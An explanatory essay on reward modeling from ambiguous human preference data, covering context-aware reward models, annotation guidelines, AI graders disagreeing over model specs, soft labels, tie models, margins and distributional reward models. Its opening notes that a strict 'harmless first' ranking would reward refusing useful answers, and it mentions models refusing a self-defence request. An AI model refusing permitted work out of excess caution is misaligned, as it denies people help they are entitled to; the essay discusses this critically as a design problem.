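Ranking the goals, as OpenAI did, works well when annotators can tell whether two responses are equal on the first goal. Christiano and colleagues could rank movement to the right above height for their Hopper robot because distance is easy to see. "Harmless first, then helpful" is harder to apply. Annotators who followed it strictly would prefer a refusal to any answer with the slightest risk, however useful. Developers avoid that result by adding exceptions, which bring back vague words like "much" and "slightly".

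Another way is to split the judgement, so that annotators or models answer a separate question for each rule. DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards both do this. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based rewards as a way to teach a model a hierarchy from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour. Separate answers show where two people disagree. Both may agree that the video game answer is helpful and that it depicts violence, and disagree only about which matters more.

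To turn these answers into a reward, the developer has to weigh them. In a simple scheme, a response earns 1 point for being helpful and loses w points for depicting violence. The compliant response scores 1 − w and the refusal scores 0, so the compliant response wins whenever w is below 1. The developer makes this trade-off once for all pairs by setting w, instead of leaving it to annotators. If the policy changes, the developer can change w and recompute the preferences without paying for new labels. But the separate questions can also be vague, and a fixed weight can't account for circumstances that no question covers.

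The last method adds the missing information to each comparison. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that many preferences would reverse under different circumstances. The best answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a dataset of such reversals. In one item, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the economics of the pizza trade. The first is better if the stated criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it is economic impact.

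Without the criterion, the two opposite preferences have the same input, so p is 0.5 and the best score difference is 0. Adding the criterion to the input lets the reward model score the responses differently in each case, so the two gradients no longer have to cancel.

Pitis and colleagues also split the possible error in two. Let c be the true context and ĉ the one the developer assumes. Let d(c) be the true score difference and d̂ the reward model's estimate. Then

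```
|d(c) − d̂(ĉ)| ≤ |d(c) − d̂(c)| + |d̂(c) − d̂(ĉ)|
```

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the reward model has the true context. The second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. A very detailed context can shrink the first term without making the whole problem easier. For example, the context "the preferred response is A" makes the comparison trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as choosing the response. Detailed guidelines have the same limit, because a rule that covers only one pair is a label for that pair.

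The table shows how often two reward models with 7 billion parameters chose the response labeled as better. One is an ordinary reward model, and the researchers trained the other further on about 34,000 samples, most of them with a stated context. The last two rows use 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

| Comparisons and context | Ordinary: without → with context | Further trained: without → with context |
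|---|---|---|
| Reversals, short criterion | 51.0% → 86.7% | 51.1% → 98.5% |
| Reversals, description of the user's situation | 51.0% → 74.9% | 51.1% → 96.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.6% → 79.3% | 77.2% → 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context written after seeing the vote | 77.6% → 85.9% | 77.2% → 90.9% |

The strong results for the reversals come from a dataset designed to make the correct choice impossible to identify without the context and easy for almost anybody with it. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small sample. The test items also come from the same process as the further training data. On the real votes, a guessed context added less than two percentage points. The large gains in the last row depend on GPT-4 having seen which answer the user preferred, which a developer couldn't arrange for new comparisons. So stating the context helps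 a great deal if the developer knows it, but the users or annotators who know it would have to write it down.

Reward models also don't always respond to the context. In one test, Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give bad answers higher ratings, so the models should mostly have chosen the response that users had rejected. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, still chose the response users preferred in 71.9% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, down from 77.1% without the instruction. With the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39.3%.

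### One view or many

These methods all assume that the developer wants annotators to apply a single standard. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, its opposite, the developer asks annotators for their own views and treats the results as a survey. A 3-to-2 split on an ambiguous comparison is then a finding about how annotators' views differ, whereas under prescriptive annotation it is a fault in the dataset.

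They argue that either approach can be right, but that developers must choose one. A social media company that needs to enforce its content policy should prescribe, while a researcher studying what people find hateful should describe. If developers don't choose, their labels follow no consistent policy and don't properly record the range of opinion. This fairly describes a comparison dataset whose only guideline is "choose the more helpful response".

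To show how much the instructions matter, the researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

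Fleiss' kappa works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. It is so low in the first and third groups because annotators who labeled at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about two thirds of the time.

Annotators in the third group had a definition and were told to apply criteria, yet they agreed no more than people who were giving their personal opinion. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. A developer who adds one sentence defining "helpful" should therefore not expect it to increase agreement much.

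The result for detailed guidelines is strong evidence that written rules can make people label consistently, at least when they are judging one concept and have two possible answers. Comparing two long responses is harder, because people may have to consider accuracy, tone, length and safety at once. Conflicts remained even in Omni-Reward, where every pair had its own written criterion.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines can't remove all subjectivity. Developers can only approach a set of rules that settles every case, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. Long guidelines also take more work to apply, since annotators need training and time to look things up. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines.

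### Graders with the same text

AI companies have written documents much longer than a set of annotation guidelines. A model specification sets out how a company's models should behave, and a constitution is a list of principles with a similar purpose. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a language model replaces the human annotator and uses such principles to choose between responses. If long and careful documents were enough to remove ambiguity, graders using the same document should agree.

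In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's model specification. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full specification and asked each to judge whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

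Across 5,000 responses, Claude and o3 agreed 67.5% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini 76.8%. Claude flagged problems in 48.1% of the responses, and the other two in about 36% each. Two graders deciding at random at those rates would agree on 51 to 54% of responses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text, and fewer to oversight or error. One user wanted a science curriculum for homeschooled children without evolution or climate change. The response left both out and contained nothing false, so o3 accepted it. Claude judged it factually unreliable because it omitted two well-established theories. No grader was consistently the strictest. Claude accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans, but o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

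They also found direct contradictions. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous content. For some requests, answering breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other. The video game request is a milder version of this. In other cases, the specification lacked detail. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer forms of self-protection, while others only refused, and the graders judged every response compliant. Graders may be able to use such a standard to judge whether each response is acceptable, but not to decide which of two acceptable responses is better, which is the judgment needed to train a reward model on comparisons.

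The requests were meant to be difficult, so disagreement should be lower in ordinary use. The three graders date from 2025, and newer models may agree more often. The method is still an inexpensive way to find gaps in the rules. A majority of the graders faulted all five OpenAI models on 9.7% of the requests where those models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where the answers were similar. A developer could start with the requests that produce the most varied answers to find rules that need work, before annotators have labeled anything.

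In a study by He, Nadeem and colleagues, five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, each rewritten from a principle in Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

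These numbers exaggerate the disagreement, because a case counts even if only one of the five models dissents. If each model independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time, the panel would still fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. Many conversations also have nothing to do with the rule. For example, it's unclear whether fixing a spreadsheet indicates a desire to benefit humanity. Some of the disagreement may come from some models treating "doesn't apply" as a pass and others treating it as a failure. A developer could fix that by letting graders mark the rule as irrelevant.

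*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines two public datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. It uses "discretion" for the freedom annotators have when principles conflict or don't settle which response is better. For example, a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating might get a frank list of possible illnesses, a referral to a doctor or some reassurance, and each satisfies a different reasonable principle. The paper concludes that annotators have far too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily.

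*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises work by Buyl and colleagues. It notes that in a large part of the data the listed principles conflict or are indifferent, so none of them decides, and that annotators disagree even when all the relevant principles favour the same response. It suggests treating disagreement in these clear cases as misreading or ignoring the principles. That may be too harsh. Buyl and colleagues say that people who provide this sort of feedback typically get limited instructions, so some annotators may never have seen the principles.

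It's hard to say whether AI annotators given the rules do better than people, because none of these studies gave both the same full specification. On the reversals built by Pitis and colleagues, when the context described the user's situation, human checkers agreed with 95% of the labels and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 74.8%. The comparison isn't quite even, since GPT-4 Turbo rated each response separately. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1% with the short criterion, so a narrow question seems to help models a lot.

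AI graders make relabelling more practical because a developer can rerun them on the whole dataset after each amendment to the guidelines, which would be slow and expensive with people. But a developer who uses only one model as the grader will not see the disagreements that a panel would reveal. He, Nadeem and colleagues warn that the same constitution could produce quite different results depending on which model interprets it.

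Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, handles conflicts between principles by something like a vote. According to Buyl and colleagues, it draws one principle at random for each judgement. If 60% of the relevant principles favour response A, then over many similar pairs A will win about 60% of the time, and the reward model will learn a score difference of 0.41. Nobody chose that number, which depends on how many principles of each kind are on the list. Adding a second version of a rule would therefore double its influence.

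### When agreement rises for the wrong reason

He, Nadeem and colleagues also tried to repair the rules automatically. One language model rewrote a rule, and a second judged responses by the new wording, reading it in twelve ways adapted from methods lawyers use to interpret statutes. The first model then kept revising the rule to bring the twelve verdicts closer together. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. For the five rules they studied, average entropy on 5,000 new conversations started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.1.

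Rewording a rule to make it clearer can also change what it requires, as two versions of the rule on torture and slavery show. The version that requires a response to "discourage and oppose" them had an entropy of 0.265, and the version that forbids a response to "promote or condone" them had an entropy of 0.027. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the second version, but a strict reader could say that it fails the first. The second is easier to apply largely because it requires less. It may well be the better rule, but its lower entropy doesn't establish that. A rule that every response satisfies would have an entropy of 0 and would never help an annotator choose between two responses.

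To avoid changing a rule's meaning, the researchers penalised large changes to the wording in one version of the method, and they asked seven people whether the meaning had shifted. Most of the seven saw no substantial shift in the revisions the researchers selected. The researchers still list as a limitation that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

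Human annotation has the same problem. Röttger and colleagues' 94% agreement shows that people followed one definition of hate speech, but a worse definition with equally detailed guidelines might have done just as well. After an amendment, a developer could therefore check the rule separately by showing the relabeled pairs to the people who set the policy and asking whether the chosen responses are the ones they want, or by showing the pairs to users and asking which response they would rather have received. If the annotators all reward brevity and most users want the 356-word necklace answer, the rule has replaced a modest error with a larger one. The share choosing that answer has fallen from 0.6 to 0, and the gradient at d = 0 has gone from −0.1 to +0.5.

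### Who writes the rule

Someone has to choose the policy that annotators apply, and for InstructGPT it was mostly the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model learned the preferences of the annotators, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and also those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases. They don't claim that either group was the right source of preferences. They think one system can't be trained to match everyone's preferences, and suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

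If the guidelines are vague, whichever annotator gets the pair still has to make this choice, and nobody outside can see how they made it. Röttger and colleagues count visibility as a main benefit of prescriptive annotation, because people can read a written policy and object to it. They add that choosing one view to enforce can mean ignoring minorities who aren't included in the process.

In an experiment that He, Nadeem and colleagues describe, Anthropic asked about 1,000 U.S. adults what an AI system's principles should be. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The developers had to filter out contradictions, such as one proposal for AI to accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and another for AI not to be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the remaining principles, such as choosing the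 "most acceptable" response, are too vague to guide an annotator.

This kind of vagueness may arise partly because it makes agreement easier. He, Nadeem and colleagues note that lawmakers use ambiguous wording to build a majority, since each side can support the meaning it prefers. Courts and agencies settle the details later and publish their decisions. He, Nadeem and colleagues find little in current AI training that does the same job. For annotation, developers could start by publishing a record of hard comparisons, with the response they chose for each and why. Later annotators could consult the record, and outsiders could dispute the decisions in it.

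## The case for keeping them: soft labels, ties and margins

A new rule may settle which necklace answer should win, and deleting the pair avoids the question, but neither uses the annotators' 3-to-2 split. People who would keep such comparisons regard the split as a measurement, like a 60-to-40 poll result. They think the mistake is to record a narrow vote or a hesitant choice as a clear win. They think the developer should record what annotators said and train with a loss that can use it.

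As models improve, a developer who drops close pairs also throws away a growing share of the labels it pays for. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses in later batches. Over time, annotators more often rated the winner "negligibly better" or said they were unsure, because two good responses are harder to tell apart.

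### Vote shares as labels

The simplest way to keep a split vote is a soft label, which for the necklace pair is 0.6. Entering the five votes as separate rows gives the same best difference in reward but five times the weight. This matters when pairs have different numbers of votes. If a developer collects three votes per pair and two more for disputed pairs, much as NVIDIA did for disputed ratings in HelpSteer2, the disputed pairs get five thirds of the weight of the others. Dividing each row's weight by the pair's number of votes makes the pairs count equally, although five votes measure the share more precisely than three and arguably should count for more.

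Label smoothing also softens hard labels, but by the same amount for every pair, for example from 1 to 0.95. The best difference is then 2.94 both for the majority label on the necklace pair and for the label on a pair where all five annotators agreed. Smoothing prevents infinite differences, but it gives the reward model no information about which comparisons were close.

Smoothing can also make labels less accurate. Suppose 5% of votes are accidental flips. These errors pull the vote share towards one half, so if the observed share is 0.6, the true share is probably slightly higher. Smoothing each of the five votes by 5% instead lowers the label to 0.59, and the best-fitting reward difference falls from 0.41 to 0.36. The correction that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 assumes the same error rate but changes the predicted probability instead of the label, which raises the best-fitting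 difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

Many datasets have only one vote per pair, which makes a soft label the same as a hard label because the share of votes is always 0 or 1. Disagreement between annotators can still show up across many similar pairs, provided that the developer keeps the rows that contradict each other. This works less well if the dataset is small, or if the reward model trains on the same rows so often that it memorises them. A developer could also buy extra votes for a sample of pairs, or only for pairs where the first annotator hesitated, though the second option would miss pairs on which people hold strong and opposite views.

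### A better fit and a worse policy

A language model can supply the missing probabilities more cheaply. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), researchers had PaLM 2-L, a Google model, judge each pair. They compared the probabilities it assigned to answering "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged over both orders of the responses. On popular RLHF datasets, most of the resulting labels were between 0.95 and 1, so they built closer pairs by matching the winning responses with new ones written by PaLM 2-L.

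They trained policies with DPO, which calculates a response's score from how much more likely the policy has become to produce it than the starting model was. The researchers compared ordinary DPO on hard labels with DPO on soft labels, and with their own method, geometric averaging, which uses the loss

```
−log σ((2p − 1) × d)
```

where p is the soft label, at least 0.5 for the response treated as the winner. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat reference answers from PaLM 2-L. Plasma Plan is a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, and its skewed version leaves out pairs with labels of 0.8 or more.

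| Dataset | Hard labels | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

These results show that soft labels don't automatically help. Ordinary soft labels did worst on the skewed dataset, where close pairs were most common, but they were the best on average at predicting which of two responses the labels favoured. Hard labels gave 94.0% accuracy on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% on pairs with GPT-4 responses and 66.3% on pairs with GPT-3.5 responses.

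The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. In their tests, each policy always produced its most likely response. With a soft label of 0.6, DPO aims to raise the odds of A over B by a fixed factor, which is about 58 when the strength of its penalty, β, is 0.1. If B was a thousand times more likely than A under the starting model, which can easily happen with long texts, B remains more likely after training. A hard label sets no limit on the increase, so training can eventually make A more likely than B.

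A small simulation shows the same effect. It has 100 possible actions with known rewards, and the training data cluster in two places, one of which has low reward. The soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the policy calculated from it still peaked in the low-reward cluster. I think this happened because the policy was held too close to its starting point, more than because the labels were wrong. A weaker penalty for moving away from that point would let accurate preferences have more effect, without labeling close calls as clear ones.

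With geometric averaging, the factor 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5, so an evenly split pair has no effect, just as if the developer had dropped it. At p = 0.6 the gradient starts at −0.1, the same as for the soft label, but at a score difference of 2.20 it is still −0.08, whereas the soft label would be pulling the scores back together. The most successful method in the study is therefore more like a gradual form of exclusion than a faithful record of the vote. PaLM 2-L also supplied the labels and evaluated the results, and its probabilities reflect one model's confidence, which may differ from how people would split.

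### Two models of a tie

Vote shares record disagreement between annotators, while a tie option records one annotator's judgement that neither response is better. The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so a developer can enter a tie only as a label of 0.5. Two older extensions of the model add a tie as a third outcome.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below some threshold. With d again the score of A minus the score of B, and a parameter ν of at least 1:

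```
P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν e^(−d))
P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + ν e^d)
P(tie)    = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)
```

If the scores are equal and ν is 2, each response wins with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and the probability of a tie is 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3. If ν is 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps a property that Rao and Kupper's lacks: the odds of A winning against B winning remain e^d, as in Bradley-Terry. Its parameter ν can be any number from 0 upwards:

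```
P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))
P(B wins) = e^(−d) × P(A wins)
P(tie)    = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))
```

With ν = 0.5, this model also gives three outcomes of 1/3 at equal scores. The two then diverge as the difference grows.

| Score difference | Rao-Kupper (ν = 2): A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson (ν = 0.5): A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
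| 0.41 | 43% / 32% / 25% | 40% / 33% / 27% |
| 2.20 | 82% / 13% / 5% | 69% / 23% / 8% |

The formulas also determine how much a tie counts in training. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is a constant times the product of the two win probabilities, so one tie has the same gradient as one vote for A plus one vote for B. Davidson's model uses the square root of that product, so a tie counts as half a vote for each. At a score difference of 2.20, a tie pushes the scores together with a gradient of 0.77 under Rao-Kupper and 0.31 under Davidson, compared with 0.4 for a Bradley-Terry label of 0.5.

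### What forcing a choice does

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button. They assume that annotators who see a tie pick a response at random. Half of the ties then become wins for the weaker response, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a difference that is too small:

```
learned d = true d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−d)) ]
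```

On the right, d is the true difference. For ν = 2, a true difference of 2.20 shrinks to 2.02. For ν = 5, small differences shrink by almost half. The learned difference never changes sign, so the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but it underestimates how much better one of them is.

This is the opposite of the usual complaint that hard labels exaggerate differences. Both can be true, because a hard label exaggerates the difference within its own pair, while random choices cancel out over many pairs. The assumption that annotators choose randomly is doubtful, though. NVIDIA's annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally helpful, so people forced to choose can sometimes find a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

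Liu and colleagues first tried correcting for the shrinkage on HH-RLHF, which has no tie labels. With ν = 5, the correction raised the test accuracy of a very small model from 53.3% to 60.4%. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, two language-model judges chose the corrected version's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner.

They then simulated ties by asking Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. They trained one policy with the tie model and another with ordinary DPO, on datasets with different proportions of ties. The tie model's advantage grew with the proportion of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie. But ordinary DPO had to treat each tie as a win, so the experiment mainly shows that treating ties as wins harms the policy. Dropping the ties might have avoided that harm just as well.

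### Ties against deletion

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, did compare keeping ties with deleting them, but they simulated the ties. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest score difference for each prompt as a tie.

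Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as wins made the policies worse on all three tasks (two in translation, one in summarisation). Entering the same pairs as ties under the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model produced policies that performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model. Staying closer fits the theory, because the best DPO policy for a true tie keeps the starting model's odds between the two responses.

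On this evidence, keeping ties gives similar results to dropping them but changes the model less. This is useful mainly when the developer wants to preserve the starting model's other abilities.

The stronger argument for keeping ties is that, on new translation pairs, the policy trained only on clear pairs was close to certain about most ties, with a preference probability near 0 or 1. Its score differences for ties had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version (both with β = 0.1). The table shows how often each policy's scores identified clear pairs and ties under the Rao-Kupper formulas.

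| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ties added as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Ties added as ties (Rao-Kupper) | 74.5% | 71.7% |

A model that never sees a tie in training gives near-equal responses very different scores, and the differences are fairly arbitrary. This supports the worry that if a pair is dropped, its scores will depend on whatever the model happens to learn from other comparisons. However, the model trained with ties is worse at recognising clear pairs, and the researchers built the test ties in the same way as the training ties.

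Two studies from 2026 deal with ties outside language modelling. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video that uses the tie formulas with the parameter set to 5, on the grounds that plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied pairs sizeable differences. *RENEW* (2026) directly compares leaving ties out with labelling them 0.5, using models that learn to predict how simple puzzles behave. The differences were small, had no consistent direction and were mostly within the margin of error. A program identified those ties exactly, so the results provide little evidence about ties that depend on human judgement.

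### Whether annotators mean the same thing by "tie"

Critics of the tie button say that annotators use it inconsistently. One annotator may press it only when two responses are practically identical, while another may press it whenever the choice takes effort. NVIDIA left the button out of HelpSteer2-Preference to prevent the second use.

Such differences can be large. When Liu and colleagues had two language models label ties in the same data, using the same question, Llama called 847 pairs ties and Qwen called 3,553, about four times as many. These counts don't show how people would label the pairs, and suitable human data are scarce because, as Chen and colleagues note, annotation guidelines usually rule ties out.

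The tie models can account for part of this inconsistency. A developer could estimate a separate ν for each annotator, so that the model gives a higher probability to ties from annotators who declare many of them. An annotator with ν = 1.5 would call a fifth of truly equal pairs ties, and one with ν = 3 would call half of them ties. This requires enough comparisons from each person, and it assumes that annotators differ only in how large a gap they need to see. If someone declares ties to save time, the ties will fall on clear pairs too. Those ties distort the Rao-Kupper model's scores most, because its gradient for a tie grows with the score difference.

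### Graded answers and the Llama 2 margin

A scale of preference strength gets some information about closeness from a single annotator. For Llama 2, Meta had annotators choose one response and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". It used the answer to set a margin m in the loss:

```
−log σ(d − m)
```

The gradient is σ(d − m) − 1, where d is the difference and m is the margin. At a difference of 2.20 with no margin, the gradient has shrunk to −0.10. With a margin of 3 it is still −0.69, so training continues to widen the gap between the two responses. The Rao-Kupper loss for a win has the same form but uses one offset for all pairs.

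Meta tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones on its helpfulness reward model. The table gives the accuracy on held-out comparisons at each level.

| Annotator's rating | Small / large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 / 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 / 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
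| Slightly better | 1/3 / 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 / 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The steady fall in accuracy down the table suggests that annotators' ratings of strength are informative. Accuracy on the lowest level is barely above chance, but the reward model may not be the cause. If a second annotator would agree with only 55% of those labels, even a perfect model couldn't do much better.

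The benefit of the margin is small, about half a point on average, and the largest gain is on the clearest pairs. The margin does not directly help with the most doubtful pairs, because a pair rated "unsure" has a margin of zero. That leaves an ordinary hard label, with no finite best difference between the two responses' scores. Meta also found that the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, more so when it was large, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

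For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because the improvement had shrunk as the dataset grew. It still collected the ratings and used them to filter out the weaker preferences, so the change counts more against the margin loss than against graded answers.

### Discounting uncertain pairs

Another approach keeps the label but reduces its influence when the evidence for it is weak. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO needs this because it makes its largest updates where the policy contradicts the label. Those updates are useful if the label is right, but DPO also makes them when the label is ambiguous or mistaken.

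They estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores for the same response they compare. Write u(A) and u(B) for the uncertainty about each response, with A as the labelled winner. Their first version subtracts the uncertainty from the reward, which leads to the loss

```
−log σ(d + u(A) − u(B))
```

If the winner is the more uncertain response, the update shrinks. If both are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel and the update doesn't shrink, although it may need to. A variant avoids this by adding the two uncertainties, so it reduces the update on doubtful pairs, whereas Llama 2's margin increases the update on clear ones.

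The table applies these methods to the necklace pair, with A as the winner. For the uncertainty penalty, it assumes that the two uncertainties add up to 1.

| Method | Gradient at d = 0 | Gradient at d = 2.20 | Best difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.50 | −0.10 | no finite value |
| Majority vote with 5% smoothing | −0.45 | −0.05 | 2.94 |
| Uncertainty penalty, added | −0.27 | −0.04 | no finite value |
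| Geometric averaging, p = 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.08 | no finite value |
| Soft label of 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0.41 |

When the scores differ by 2.20, only the soft label reduces the difference. Smoothing starts to reduce it above 2.94. The discounting methods slow the growth of the difference, but they still treat the pair as a win for A.

Houliston and colleagues prefer a third version, which multiplies each response's score by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. Training then pushes harder on uncertain pairs at first and eases off sooner, rather than simply discounting them. If the factor is 1.3 for both responses, the gradient goes from −0.50 to −0.65 at d = 0 and from −0.10 to −0.07 at d = 2.20. In tests on HH-RLHF with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, they report better overall results than with ordinary DPO, and better answers to prompts whose responses had high uncertainty.

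An ensemble can also miss the kind of ambiguity in the necklace example. If annotators split 60 to 40 on thousands of similar pairs, every reward model in the ensemble may learn the same reward difference of 0.41. Because the models agree, the estimated uncertainty would be close to zero, and the pair would get almost no discount even though the annotators were divided.

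## The case for keeping them: reward models that predict disagreement

A soft label preserves the vote on the necklace pair, but a single-score reward model can represent it only as a small gap between two scores, as it would for two responses that hardly differ. The best-fitting gap is 0 whether everyone finds two responses equal or half of people firmly prefer each one. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs more than one number per response. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response, and a wide spread is meant to indicate that people would disagree about it.

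Reward models that give each response a single score often don't score two responses close together when annotators disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the winner, and 0.86 apart when most of them saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 on pairs with diverging preferences, and it rose to 1.34 when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. Responses that provoke strong preferences in both directions probably differ in obvious ways, and those differences affect the model's scores.

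Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't fix this. On MultiPref, it lowered the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave its favoured response from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. The model became less confident on all types of pairs, but its preferences on divided pairs were still similar to those on agreed pairs.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores predicts disagreement. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer who drops pairs with small gaps, as Lin and colleagues propose, would therefore miss many of the strongest disagreements.

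### A mean and a spread for each response

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose treats a response's score as a draw from a normal distribution. Roughly, the draw is the score that a randomly chosen annotator would give. For each response the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B is then also normally distributed, with

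```
mean     = μ(A) − μ(B)
variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ σ(A) σ(B)
```

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators who judge similar responses alike. Someone who dislikes numbered lists will mark down both responses if both use them, so the difference between the scores varies less than either score does. The researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, times a tuned constant between 0 and 1. They use ρ only in training, since a new pair has no votes to calculate it from.

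Fixed thresholds turn the difference into an answer. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and one above 1.5 means A is significantly better. The same cut-offs on the negative side apply to B. The area under the normal curve between two thresholds is the predicted share of annotators giving that answer. Training reduces the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares, so ties and dissenting votes all affect the model.

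The table works this out for two pairs, with made-up means and standard deviations and with ρ at 0.

| | Near-equal pair | Necklace pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviations of A and B | 0.32 and 0.24 | 1.6 and 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A significantly better | 0% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 19% |
| Tie | 77% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 7% | 15% |
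| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |
| A's score is higher | 60% | 60% |

If annotators had to pick a winner, both pairs would split 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry model would learn a reward difference of 0.41 for each. Graded ratings distinguish the pairs. If three annotators rate the long necklace answer significantly better and two rate the short one significantly better, training widens the spreads until the reward model predicts strong preferences in both directions.

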